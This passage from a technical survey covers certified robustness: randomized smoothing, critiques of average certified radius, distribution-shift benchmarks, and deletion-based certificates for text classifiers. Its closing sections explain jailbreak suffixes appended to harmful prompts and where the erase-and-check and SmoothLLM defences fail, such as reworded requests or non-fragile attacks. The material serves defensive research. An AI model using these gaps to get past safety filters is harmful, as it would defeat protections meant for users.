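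| Probably approximately global certification | The sample of inputs and the new input | Every perturbation up to the stated radius, with rare exceptions among inputs | The received input comes from the sampled distribution |

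## What tests measure and whether one robustness brings the other

A guarantee is useful only if real models reach a worthwhile radius or accuracy, which developers have to test. They usually test certificates on data like the training data. In experiments that also shifted the data, smoothed models lost much of their certified radius on corrupted images, and training against attacks rarely made a model more accurate on new kinds of data.

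### Sampling error in certified accuracy

Certification is slow, so most certified accuracy curves come from few test images. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics card would take 64 days. Researchers often use 500 images instead. For a measured certified accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx4.4\text{ percentage points}.$$

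With 100 images the margin is 9.8 points, and with 10,000 it is one point.

Comparisons between two models are more precise if both are tested on the same images. Suppose that one model certifies 260 of 500 images and another certifies 250. If 20 images are certified only by the first model and 10 only by the second, the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of 1.1 points. With separate samples of 500 images, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Readers can't calculate the smaller error from the two published percentages alone, because it depends on how many images the models disagree on. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs.

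### The case against the average certified radius

Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the average certified radius (ACR) because it rewards a classifier that always returns one label and gives far more weight to improvements on easy images than on hard ones. With $\sigma=1$, raising the correct class's vote share from 60% to 61% adds 0.026 to the radius, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.27. An image counts as zero until the correct class has more than half the votes, so improvements below that threshold do not change ACR.

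The ranking of two models can also depend on how many noisy copies the tester draws. In an example from the paper, the images are split evenly between two classes. One classifier always returns the same label, and the other gives the correct label 90% of the votes on every image. The table gives their ACRs for $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$.

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same label | 90% of votes correct on every image |
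|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR, even though it gets half of the images wrong and the other classifier gets them all right. At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9, while the other's is below 1.3.

Sun, Mao and colleagues then tried to reach a high ACR by concentrating on easy images. They started with ordinary noise training and, after a warm-up, discarded the images that the network usually got wrong under noise. They then trained more often on images with larger estimated radii. They also searched for harmful noise by changing the direction of each noise vector while keeping its length. On CIFAR-10, this method reached a higher ACR than every earlier method they compared. On ImageNet, it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best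 earlier method's gain over noise training.

The table gives ACR and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$. CAT-RS is the earlier method with the highest ACR.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images, full recipe | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
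| Easy images, without the search for harmful noise | 0.672 | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |

The two methods with the highest ACR lose six to nine points of ordinary accuracy, which ACR alone does not show. But the method in the last row, which discards hard images and favours easy ones, loses almost no ordinary accuracy compared with noise training and has higher certified accuracy at every positive radius. A higher ACR can therefore reflect a real improvement, and Sun, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii.

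ACR has strongly influenced which methods researchers consider best. Of 13 conference papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024, seven claimed the best results based on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting, for each radius, the highest certified accuracy at any noise level. If the number of noisy copies varies, they suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test images. At a given noise level, the share of images on which the correct class has at least a fraction $p$ of the votes equals the certified accuracy at radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, apart from the allowance for sampling error. The distribution therefore contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve, but readers can use it to calculate the result for any number of copies.

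### Tests under distribution shift

Researchers test robustness to distribution shift with either artificial corruptions or data that differ for natural reasons. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. With artificial corruptions, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can increase the severity gradually, but developers may end up preparing their models for these particular corruptions.

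Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) found a likely case of this in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They added AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations, to the noise training of a smoothed classifier. Average ACR rose slightly on CIFAR-10-C, from 0.363 to 0.372, but fell from 0.314 to 0.304 on a newer collection with different corruptions. They attribute the difference mainly to the overlap between AutoAugment's alterations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

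WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue images from a new hospital. It includes iWildCam, the animal photographs on which Aolaritei and colleagues tested their prediction sets. DomainBed uses datasets with several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The developer trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out. Developers normally choose their settings on held-out data from the training domains, because tuning on the test domain would mean it was no longer unseen.

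For datasets with known groups, such as Waterbirds, researchers report worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy. The worst-group figure tends to be too low, because the group that scores lowest does so partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of five groups and the test set has 100 images per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 75%.

No single shift can represent all the others. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced four datasets with changes in image style, blurriness, location, camera operation and more. Using larger models and artificially altering the training images helped with some real shifts. Some methods consistently helped when textures and other local details changed, but not when the geographic location did. No method improved robustness on every shift.

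### Accuracy on old and new data

Models that are more accurate on the original test set are usually also more accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents this pattern with about 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. When both accuracies are rescaled with $\Phi^{-1}$ and plotted against each other, with one point per model, the points often lie close to a straight line.

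A method that improves accuracy on shifted data may therefore only make the model more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses two measures to separate general accuracy gains from robustness gains. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Relative robustness is the model's accuracy on shifted data minus that of the same network trained without the method.

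Suppose an ordinary network has an accuracy of 76% on the original data and 60% on shifted data, and training against attacks changes these to 62% and 52%. If the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 45% for a model with an original accuracy of 62%, the attack-trained model has an effective robustness of +7 points (52 − 45) and a relative robustness of −8 points (52 − 60). It is more accurate on the shifted data than the line predicts, but less accurate there than the ordinary network.

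The paper found this pattern in models trained against norm-bounded attacks, using two video datasets that test whether a model stays correct on neighbouring frames. Effective robustness averaged +6.7 and +4.9 points on the two datasets, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 models.

The line also has exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) argues that higher accuracy on the original data can go with lower accuracy on the new data. This can happen when a model relies on a feature that predicts the label only in the training data, such as the background in Waterbirds. A developer who then picks the model with the highest accuracy on the original data will get one that does worse on the new data than the alternatives.

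### Specialized methods and pretrained models

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare ordinary training with methods designed for new domains. When they tuned all of them with equal care, ordinary training did about as well as the specialized methods. Soon afterwards, WILDS reported that models were much less accurate on shifted data than on the original data, and that existing methods for distribution shift did not close the gap.

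Pretraining on very large and varied data has been more successful. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions on the web. It can classify a dataset's images without training on that dataset, and on several shifted versions of ImageNet it was far more accurate than its accuracy on the original would predict. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that this robustness comes mainly from the diversity of the training data. If a model has trained on many sketches as well as photographs, for example, a test on sketches is no longer a shift.

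The same explanation implies a limit. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* tested each shift at several strengths and found that CLIP can be very sensitive to shifts that are rare in its pretraining data.

### Certificates on corrupted images

Smoothed classifiers seem well prepared for corruptions because they are trained on very noisy images. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested this by certifying corrupted test images from CIFAR-10-C ($\sigma=0.25$) and ImageNet-C ($\sigma=0.5$). They grouped the corruptions by whether they mainly affect fine detail (such as noise), intermediate structure (such as blur) or broad patterns of light and dark (such as fog).

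The table gives ACR for three ways of training the base classifier. FourierMix is their own method.

| Dataset and training | Clean images | Fine detail | Intermediate | Broad patterns | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.363 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and consistency | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.439 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix and consistency | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.460 |
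| ImageNet, noise | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet, noise and consistency | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.395 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix and consistency | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 | 0.397 |

The corruptions reduced the ACR of noise-trained classifiers by 21% on CIFAR-10 and by 57% on ImageNet. The certificates on corrupted images are still valid, but the classifier is wrong more often or its votes are closer, so it certifies less. ACR combines these two effects and is also biased towards easy images, so these results do not show how many images lost their certificates altogether.

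Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the corruptions themselves are not too difficult, because the best networks for CIFAR-10-C remain accurate on all three groups. That comparison is uneven because those networks had training suited to corruptions and were scored on accuracy instead of certified radius. A fairer test would compare the smoothed classifiers with ordinary networks on the same measure.

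### The frequency explanation

An image can be described as a sum of waves, with low frequencies forming its broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming its fine detail. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, while Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. As noise increases, it therefore hides fine detail well before the broad pattern, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the broad pattern. The network tolerates corruptions that mainly affect fine detail but is vulnerable to those that alter the broad pattern.

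Studies disagree about whether robust training helps against corruptions because the overall result can depend on the mix of corruptions in the test. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that noise training and adversarial training both helped against high-frequency corruptions but hurt performance on low-frequency ones.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested the explanation directly by adding a single wave of Euclidean length 4 to each CIFAR-10 image, repeating the test for every frequency. For models trained with noise, with the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues, or with MACER, ACR was always below 0.3 at low and intermediate frequencies and much higher at high frequencies. All the waves had the same Euclidean length, so perturbation size cannot explain the difference.

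The corruption results are weaker evidence for the frequency explanation. With noise training on CIFAR-10-C, fog and reduced contrast had ACRs of 0.187 and 0.137. The other three broad-pattern corruptions (brightness, snow and frost) averaged 0.393, higher than the intermediate group's 0.353.

Fog also reduces contrast, which shrinks certificates for a simpler reason. Halving the contrast of all images halves the distances between them. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ then hides as much as noise with $\sigma=0.5$ would at full contrast, and an attacker needs a perturbation only half as large. Even an ideal classifier would certify smaller radii on such images, so part of the drop does not come from training bias.

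FourierMix aims to spread the variation in the training images evenly over all frequencies. It multiplies the strength of each wave in an image by a random factor, shifts the wave's position slightly and mixes the result with the original image. A consistency penalty discourages different predictions for different versions of the same image. Together, FourierMix and the penalty raised average ACR on CIFAR-10-C by 27% over noise training. The penalty seems to matter more than the image changes, because noise training with a simpler consistency penalty achieved most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C and nearly all of it on ImageNet-C.

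Another approach is to choose the smoothing noise to suit the expected corruption. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies predictions against transformations such as blur by randomizing the transformation itself, and it also improved accuracy on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions in its tests. Only a small gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy would support the paper's claim that its certificates are close to the best possible. Its evidence is that accuracy under attack was always higher, but this is true of any valid certificate.

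### Resistance to attacks after a shift

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how well models trained to resist attacks keep that resistance when the data change. They ran 60,700 evaluations on 706 models. For each model, they attacked images from the original test set, from four natural variants of it and from versions corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity. To save computing time, they used an attack that is about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack and gives similar results. Separately, they tested the models on the original images with six attacks not seen in training.

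| Models trained to resist | Average loss on shifted data | Average loss under unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any colour value, CIFAR-10 | 18 points | 18 points |
| Euclidean length of the change, CIFAR-10 | 20 points | 42 points |
| Largest change to any colour value, ImageNet | 27 points | 22 points |

These are losses in accuracy under attack.

Models that resisted attacks better on the original data usually also resisted them better on shifted data, with a strong linear relation between the two. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had already analysed how robust models behave under distribution shift, but it covered only three shifts and 39 models with similar architectures, as Li and colleagues note on their benchmark's website. From their own larger collection, Li and colleagues predict that existing methods can reach at most 43% accuracy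 under attack on shifted ImageNet data.

They also conclude that improving robustness on the original data brings diminishing returns, because more robust models lose more points when the data shifts. On CIFAR-10, for example, the score of the most robust model in their summary fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on shifted data, while the score of the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The stronger model still kept a larger share of its robustness (63% against 58%). Its lead shrank from 27 points to 19, so most of the improvement remained on shifted data.

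Some models depart sharply from the trend. One that ranked 22nd on the original data fell to 57th overall because Gaussian noise cut its accuracy under attack by 46 points, compared with an average drop of 9. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because it was robust to unfamiliar attacks.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues studied the question on four DomainBed datasets in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022). They trained ResNet-50s on several domains and tested them on another, with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2/255.

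| Dataset | New domain, no attack, ordinary training | New domain, no attack, adversarial training | Training domains, under attack, adversarial training | New domain, under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |

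Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy in the new domain on all four datasets. It did make models more resistant to attacks there, since models with ordinary training scored below 1% under attack on every dataset. But on TerraIncognita, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, almost none of that resistance carried over to new locations.

Earlier research had found that adversarially trained networks are better starting points for new tasks. Alhamoud and colleagues explain that those studies allowed fine-tuning on data from the new task, while their own did not. They also report that certified robustness from smoothing carries over to new domains, both for changes to pixels and for deformations such as rotation. Visual similarity between the old and new domains did not predict how well robustness carried over.

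### Certification and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet imply security. They point out that an altered image can have a valid certificate for the wrong class, and that attackers need not keep their changes small in the norm that the certificate uses.

The $\ell_p$ norm of a change $\delta$ is $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The Euclidean length is the case $p=2$, and $p=\infty$ gives the largest change to any single value. If a certificate has radius $r_p$ in the $\ell_p$ norm and the input has $d$ values, it covers an attacker who uses the $\ell_q$ norm only up to

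$$r_q=\min\big(1,\;d^{\,1/q-1/p}\big)\,r_p.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers simultaneous changes of at most $0.5/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.009$ to every value, or 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. The usual attack test on CIFAR-10 allows 8 levels. The certificate cannot rule out a successful attack of that size, though such an attack may still fail.

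The mismatch is worse for rotations and other geometric changes. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, although a person would hardly notice. Cullen and colleagues add that users often cannot interpret a radius even in the right norm. A ball of radius 2 around an image might contain many other clean images in one dataset and none in another.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who knows the radius can avoid searching within it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted people. A defender can reply that this knowledge speeds up the search but does not weaken the guarantee, because a successful attack on a correctly labelled image still has to go beyond the radius. Secrecy also gives little protection against attackers who have the model's weights and can compute the radius themselves.

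Cullen and colleagues themselves discuss another reply, that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" gives users a false sense of security and may lead them to neglect other defences. This is plausible, but they support it with a comparison to differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, rather than with evidence about how users of certified models behave.

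Defenders can also answer the objection about norms by certifying robustness to the changes that attackers actually make. *GSmooth*, the colour certificates of Kumar and colleagues, and the smoothing methods for text all do this. Cullen and colleagues call for more such work, although each certificate covers only the kinds of change it was designed for.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how developers present certificates. Cullen and colleagues want them to describe a certificate as a limited assurance for a stated kind of attack, size of change and data distribution. Developers often omit the data distribution, which can seriously mislead users. A user who had seen only the noise-trained ImageNet classifier's results on clean images would have overestimated its average radius on corrupted images by more than a factor of two.

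## Both guarantees applied to language models

Text differs from images in ways that affect both guarantees. An image has a fixed number of colour values, and each can change by a tiny amount. A text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a token can change only by becoming a different token. Adding or removing a token also changes the length of the text. The radius $r$ therefore counts edits, which are insertions, deletions and substitutions of single tokens. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other.

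Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "likes" becoming "hates". If a classifier correctly labels "He likes cats" as positive with a certified radius of 1, it must also label "He hates cats" as positive, which is wrong. A larger certified radius is therefore not always an improvement for text. Some earlier defences avoid this problem by certifying only against the replacement of words with synonyms.

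Free-text answers are also difficult to certify, because a certificate proves that an output stays the same, but two differently worded answers can be equally good. Researchers therefore either make the model choose from a short list of labels or use a judge, a second program that classifies each answer as acceptable or not. With a judge, the guarantee applies to the judge's classification, which may be wrong.

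### Voting over shortened texts

RS-Del uses random deletion instead of Gaussian noise. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each token in each copy independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the base classifier on every copy, and takes a vote over the results.

Suppose that an attacker replaces one word of an e-mail. Pair each shortened copy of the original with the copy of the altered e-mail that lacks the same positions. With probability $p_{\text{del}}$ the altered position is missing from both, so the two copies are identical and get the same label. The vote shares can therefore differ by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}$. If the attacker replaces $r$ words, all of them disappear with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A class with a vote share of at least $p_A$ keeps its majority if

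$$p_A-\big(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\big)>\tfrac12 .$$

The same bound covers an attacker's insertions and deletions, although the method only deletes words. The method deletes an inserted word with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, which leaves a random shortening of the original, so the share is at least $p_{\text{del}}\,p_A$. This is never lower than the bound for a substitution. If the attacker deletes a word and the share becomes $s$, then $p_A\le p_{\text{del}}\,s+(1-p_{\text{del}})$, so the lower bound on $s$ is also at least as high as the one for a substitution. The certificate therefore holds for any mixture of $r$ edits.

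With $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the base classifier receives about 23 words of a 230-word e-mail at a time. If 95% of the votes are for "spam", five edits leave a share of at least $0.95-(1-0.590)=54\%$, while six could reduce it to 48%, so the certified radius is 5. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only 6, because $0.9^7$ is below one half. A radius above 6 requires deleting more of the text.

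RS-Del was designed to detect malicious software, where the tokens are the bytes of a program. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes, one less than the formula's maximum. Certified accuracy at radius 128 was 91%. The argument for Lévy–Prokhorov shifts also applies to edit distance. If a shift keeps the labels and changes at most 5% of programs by more than 128 bytes, accuracy is at least 86%, apart from sampling error.

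### Deletion compared with masking

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the certificate to several classes and applies it to RoBERTa. It compares the method with RanMASK, which replaces random words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. Masking preserves a text's length, so masked copies of two texts with different lengths are never identical. RanMASK's certificate therefore covers only substitutions and gives no guarantee if an attacker inserts even one word.

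| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
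| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

On two datasets, the median radius for deletion equals the maximum of 6. Film reviews are harder to certify, probably because a single word such as "not" can determine whether a review is positive. Each certificate has a failure probability of 5%, fifty times the usual value for images, and requires 5,000 runs of the model. ProxC's test for language models requires far fewer runs but provides no guarantee for individual texts.

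Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognizable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the deletion rate depend on the number of tokens $|x|$:

$$\psi(x)=\max\!\Big(p_{\text{min}},\;1-\frac{k}{|x|}\Big).$$

Here $p_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest permitted deletion rate, and $k$ is roughly the number of tokens that remain in a long text. With $k=23$, the program deletes 90% of a 230-word e-mail and 97.7% of a 1,000-word one. An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate, so the fixed-rate formula no longer applies. The program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to $r$, using a bound that allows for two different rates.

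On four datasets, again with RoBERTa, the adaptive methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with the fixed-rate methods. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional word of radius multiplies this number by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five words.

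### Intrusion detection with language models

The largest language models with per-input certificates in this section have 8 billion parameters and classify network traffic from text descriptions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) fine-tunes LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B to sort connections into three to five classes, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. The method adds Gaussian noise to a connection's numerical features before a program converts them into a text prompt. The standard radius formula therefore applies, and the radius measures changes to these features rather than the number of changed tokens.

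Only the features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers, receive noise. There are 14 to 27 of them, depending on the dataset. The certificate covers changes to these features and assumes that all the others stay the same.

The table gives certified accuracy with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$. The larger radius, between 0.19 and 0.26, covers a simultaneous change of 0.05 in every controllable feature. The last column shows models trained and certified with noise on all features.

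| Dataset and model | Trained without noise, radius 0.05 | Noise on controllable features, radius 0.05 | Noise on controllable features, larger radius | Noise on all features, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 21% | 76% | 69% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 14% | 68% | 55% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 33% | 82% | 65% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 57% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
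| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | not reported | 76% | 65% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | not reported | 69% | 65% | 52% |

Training with noise matters most. For RT-IoT2022, two noisy copies of each training example were too few, and the models certified only 4% and 10%. The table shows the results with four copies. The paper's headline advantage of 72 points over ordinary smoothing comes from testing ordinary smoothing on a model trained with noise only on the controllable features. When ordinary smoothing uses models trained with noise on all features, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 is 19 and 4 points, and on HIKARI-2021 LLaMA3-8B does better with noise on all features. Li also certified the models trained with noise on all features on random sets of features, each the same size as the controllable set. Average certified accuracy was 72% for the random sets and 70% for the controllable features.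 Choosing the controllable features therefore makes the certificate relevant to the attacker but does not reliably make it easier to obtain.

Some controllable features are flags with a value of 0 or 1, and no certificate in the table can cover an attacker who switches even one. Switching a flag is a change of length 1, while the largest possible radius with 200 noisy copies and $\sigma=0.25$ is 0.456. Li describes the certificate as conservative for flags because no attacker within the radius can switch one, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it.

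Certifying one model on 120 to 168 connections from one dataset, at three noise levels, took one to two hours on a single graphics card. With so few connections, the 76% for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 has a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 82%.

### Certified filtering of harmful prompts

A chatbot should refuse harmful requests, but attackers can add strings of tokens that make it comply. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, place a filter in front of the chatbot that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect the filter against up to $r$ tokens at the end of a prompt, their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows:

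1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat this until $r$ tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions as harmful.

If an attacker appends at most $r$ tokens to a harmful prompt, erasing tokens one at a time from the end recovers the original within $r$ steps. Running a filter on the full prompt and each shortened version therefore catches the attack whenever the filter recognizes the original. For a deterministic filter, this is a per-input certificate with no failure probability, and it holds however the attacker finds the tokens.

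The same argument shows that, for harmful prompts from any distribution, the average detection rate under attack is at least the filter's detection rate on the original prompts. Llama 2, when prompted to act as the filter, detected 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in the AdvBench collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, detected all 120 test prompts from the same collection. These are also the certified detection rates under attack, for any value of $r$.

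A larger $r$ takes more time and can cause more false alarms, since a safe prompt has to pass every check. When checking for up to 20 tokens added at the end, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. If the attacker can insert tokens at scattered positions, the program must try every way of removing up to $r$ tokens. For a 20-token prompt and $r=6$, this takes 60,460 checks, compared with 7 when tokens are added only at the end. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt for scattered insertions was 0.32 seconds for $r=2$ and 28 seconds for $r=6$.

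Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in tests where the attack added text to the end, but this shortcut has no certificate. The full procedure doesn't cover attacks that reword the request or add more than $r$ tokens, and it can't help when the filter misses the original harmful prompt.

### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes $N$ copies of a chatbot's prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and *SmoothLLM* returns one of the answers that agree with the majority verdict.

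SmoothLLM relies on the fact that automatically generated attack strings often stop working after small changes. In tests on Vicuna and Llama 2, replacing 10% of the characters in such strings reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM also reduced the success of four published attacks, two of them to nearly zero.

Its guarantee assumes that a string is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack succeeds if fewer than $k$ of the string's characters change and fails if $k$ or more do. The probability $u$ that one altered copy is harmless then follows from counting how many changes are likely to fall within the string. The defence succeeds with probability

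$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\,u^t(1-u)^{N-t}.$$

With $N=11$ and $u=0.8$, this is 98.8%. If $u$ is 0.4, the vote lowers the defence's success rate to 25%.

Unlike the radius theorem for Gaussian smoothing, this formula holds only for attacks with the assumed fragility, which nobody can check for an attack that does not exist yet. An attack phrased as an ordinary request may also still work after a few misspellings. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens the assumption by allowing attacks a small chance of success, estimated from tests, after $k$ changes. If that chance is 20%, $u$ in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and the defence's success rate falls from 98.8% to 83%. The paper tested only models with 7 billion parameters and acknowledges that its estimates may not carry over to other attacks and models.

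### Failure rates over a distribution of prompts

Another approach certifies an average rather than the worst case. Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues use it to certify language models' knowledge and bias. A developer writes a program that generates random prompts, for instance by picking a fact, a wording for the question and some irrelevant text. The developer defines what counts as a failure, draws $n$ independent prompts, counts the failures and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true failure rate. With 12 failures in 1,000 prompts and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound is about 2.7%.

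Computing this bound requires no access to the model's weights and no assumption about how the model works. But the bound doesn't certify any single prompt. If the program can generate 10,000 equally likely prompts, a failure rate of 1.2% could mean that the model always fails on 120 of them. Someone could find those prompts by searching for them, and even a person who draws 100 prompts at random has a 70% chance of seeing at least one failure.

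The bound also does not hold when the distribution of questions shifts. If the model fails on 0.2% of questions in formal language and 20% of those in slang, raising the share of slang questions from 5% to 50% raises the overall failure rate from 1.2% to 10.1%, far above the certified 2.7%.

More samples do not remove this limitation. The 92% detection rate for erase-and-check was estimated from 60,000 draws from AdvBench to average out Llama 2's randomness, which gives an error of less than one point with 99.9% confidence. But all the draws came from the same 520 prompts. As an estimate for other harmful prompts of the same kind, the rate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, and its margin for different kinds of prompts is unknown.

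### What is certified for large models

The per-input certificates for language models' own predictions cover only classifiers with at most 8 billion parameters and a few possible labels, not the free-text answers of a large chatbot. Deletion smoothing works for spam detection because a tenth of an e-mail is usually enough to recognize spam, but a tenth of the words in an instruction is rarely enough to tell what the user wants. Free-text answers also seldom match word for word, so voting on them requires a judge to decide which ones agree.

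Erase-and-check can protect a chatbot of any size because its certificate applies only to the filter. The certificate guarantees that the filter will reject certain prompts, but it doesn't cover how the chatbot answers prompts that pass.

Bounds over prompt distributions are the most practical option for large commercial models, since anyone who can send a thousand prompts can compute one. The bound applies only to the version of the model that answered those prompts, so the developer has to repeat the test if the provider updates the model, even if users' prompts have not changed.
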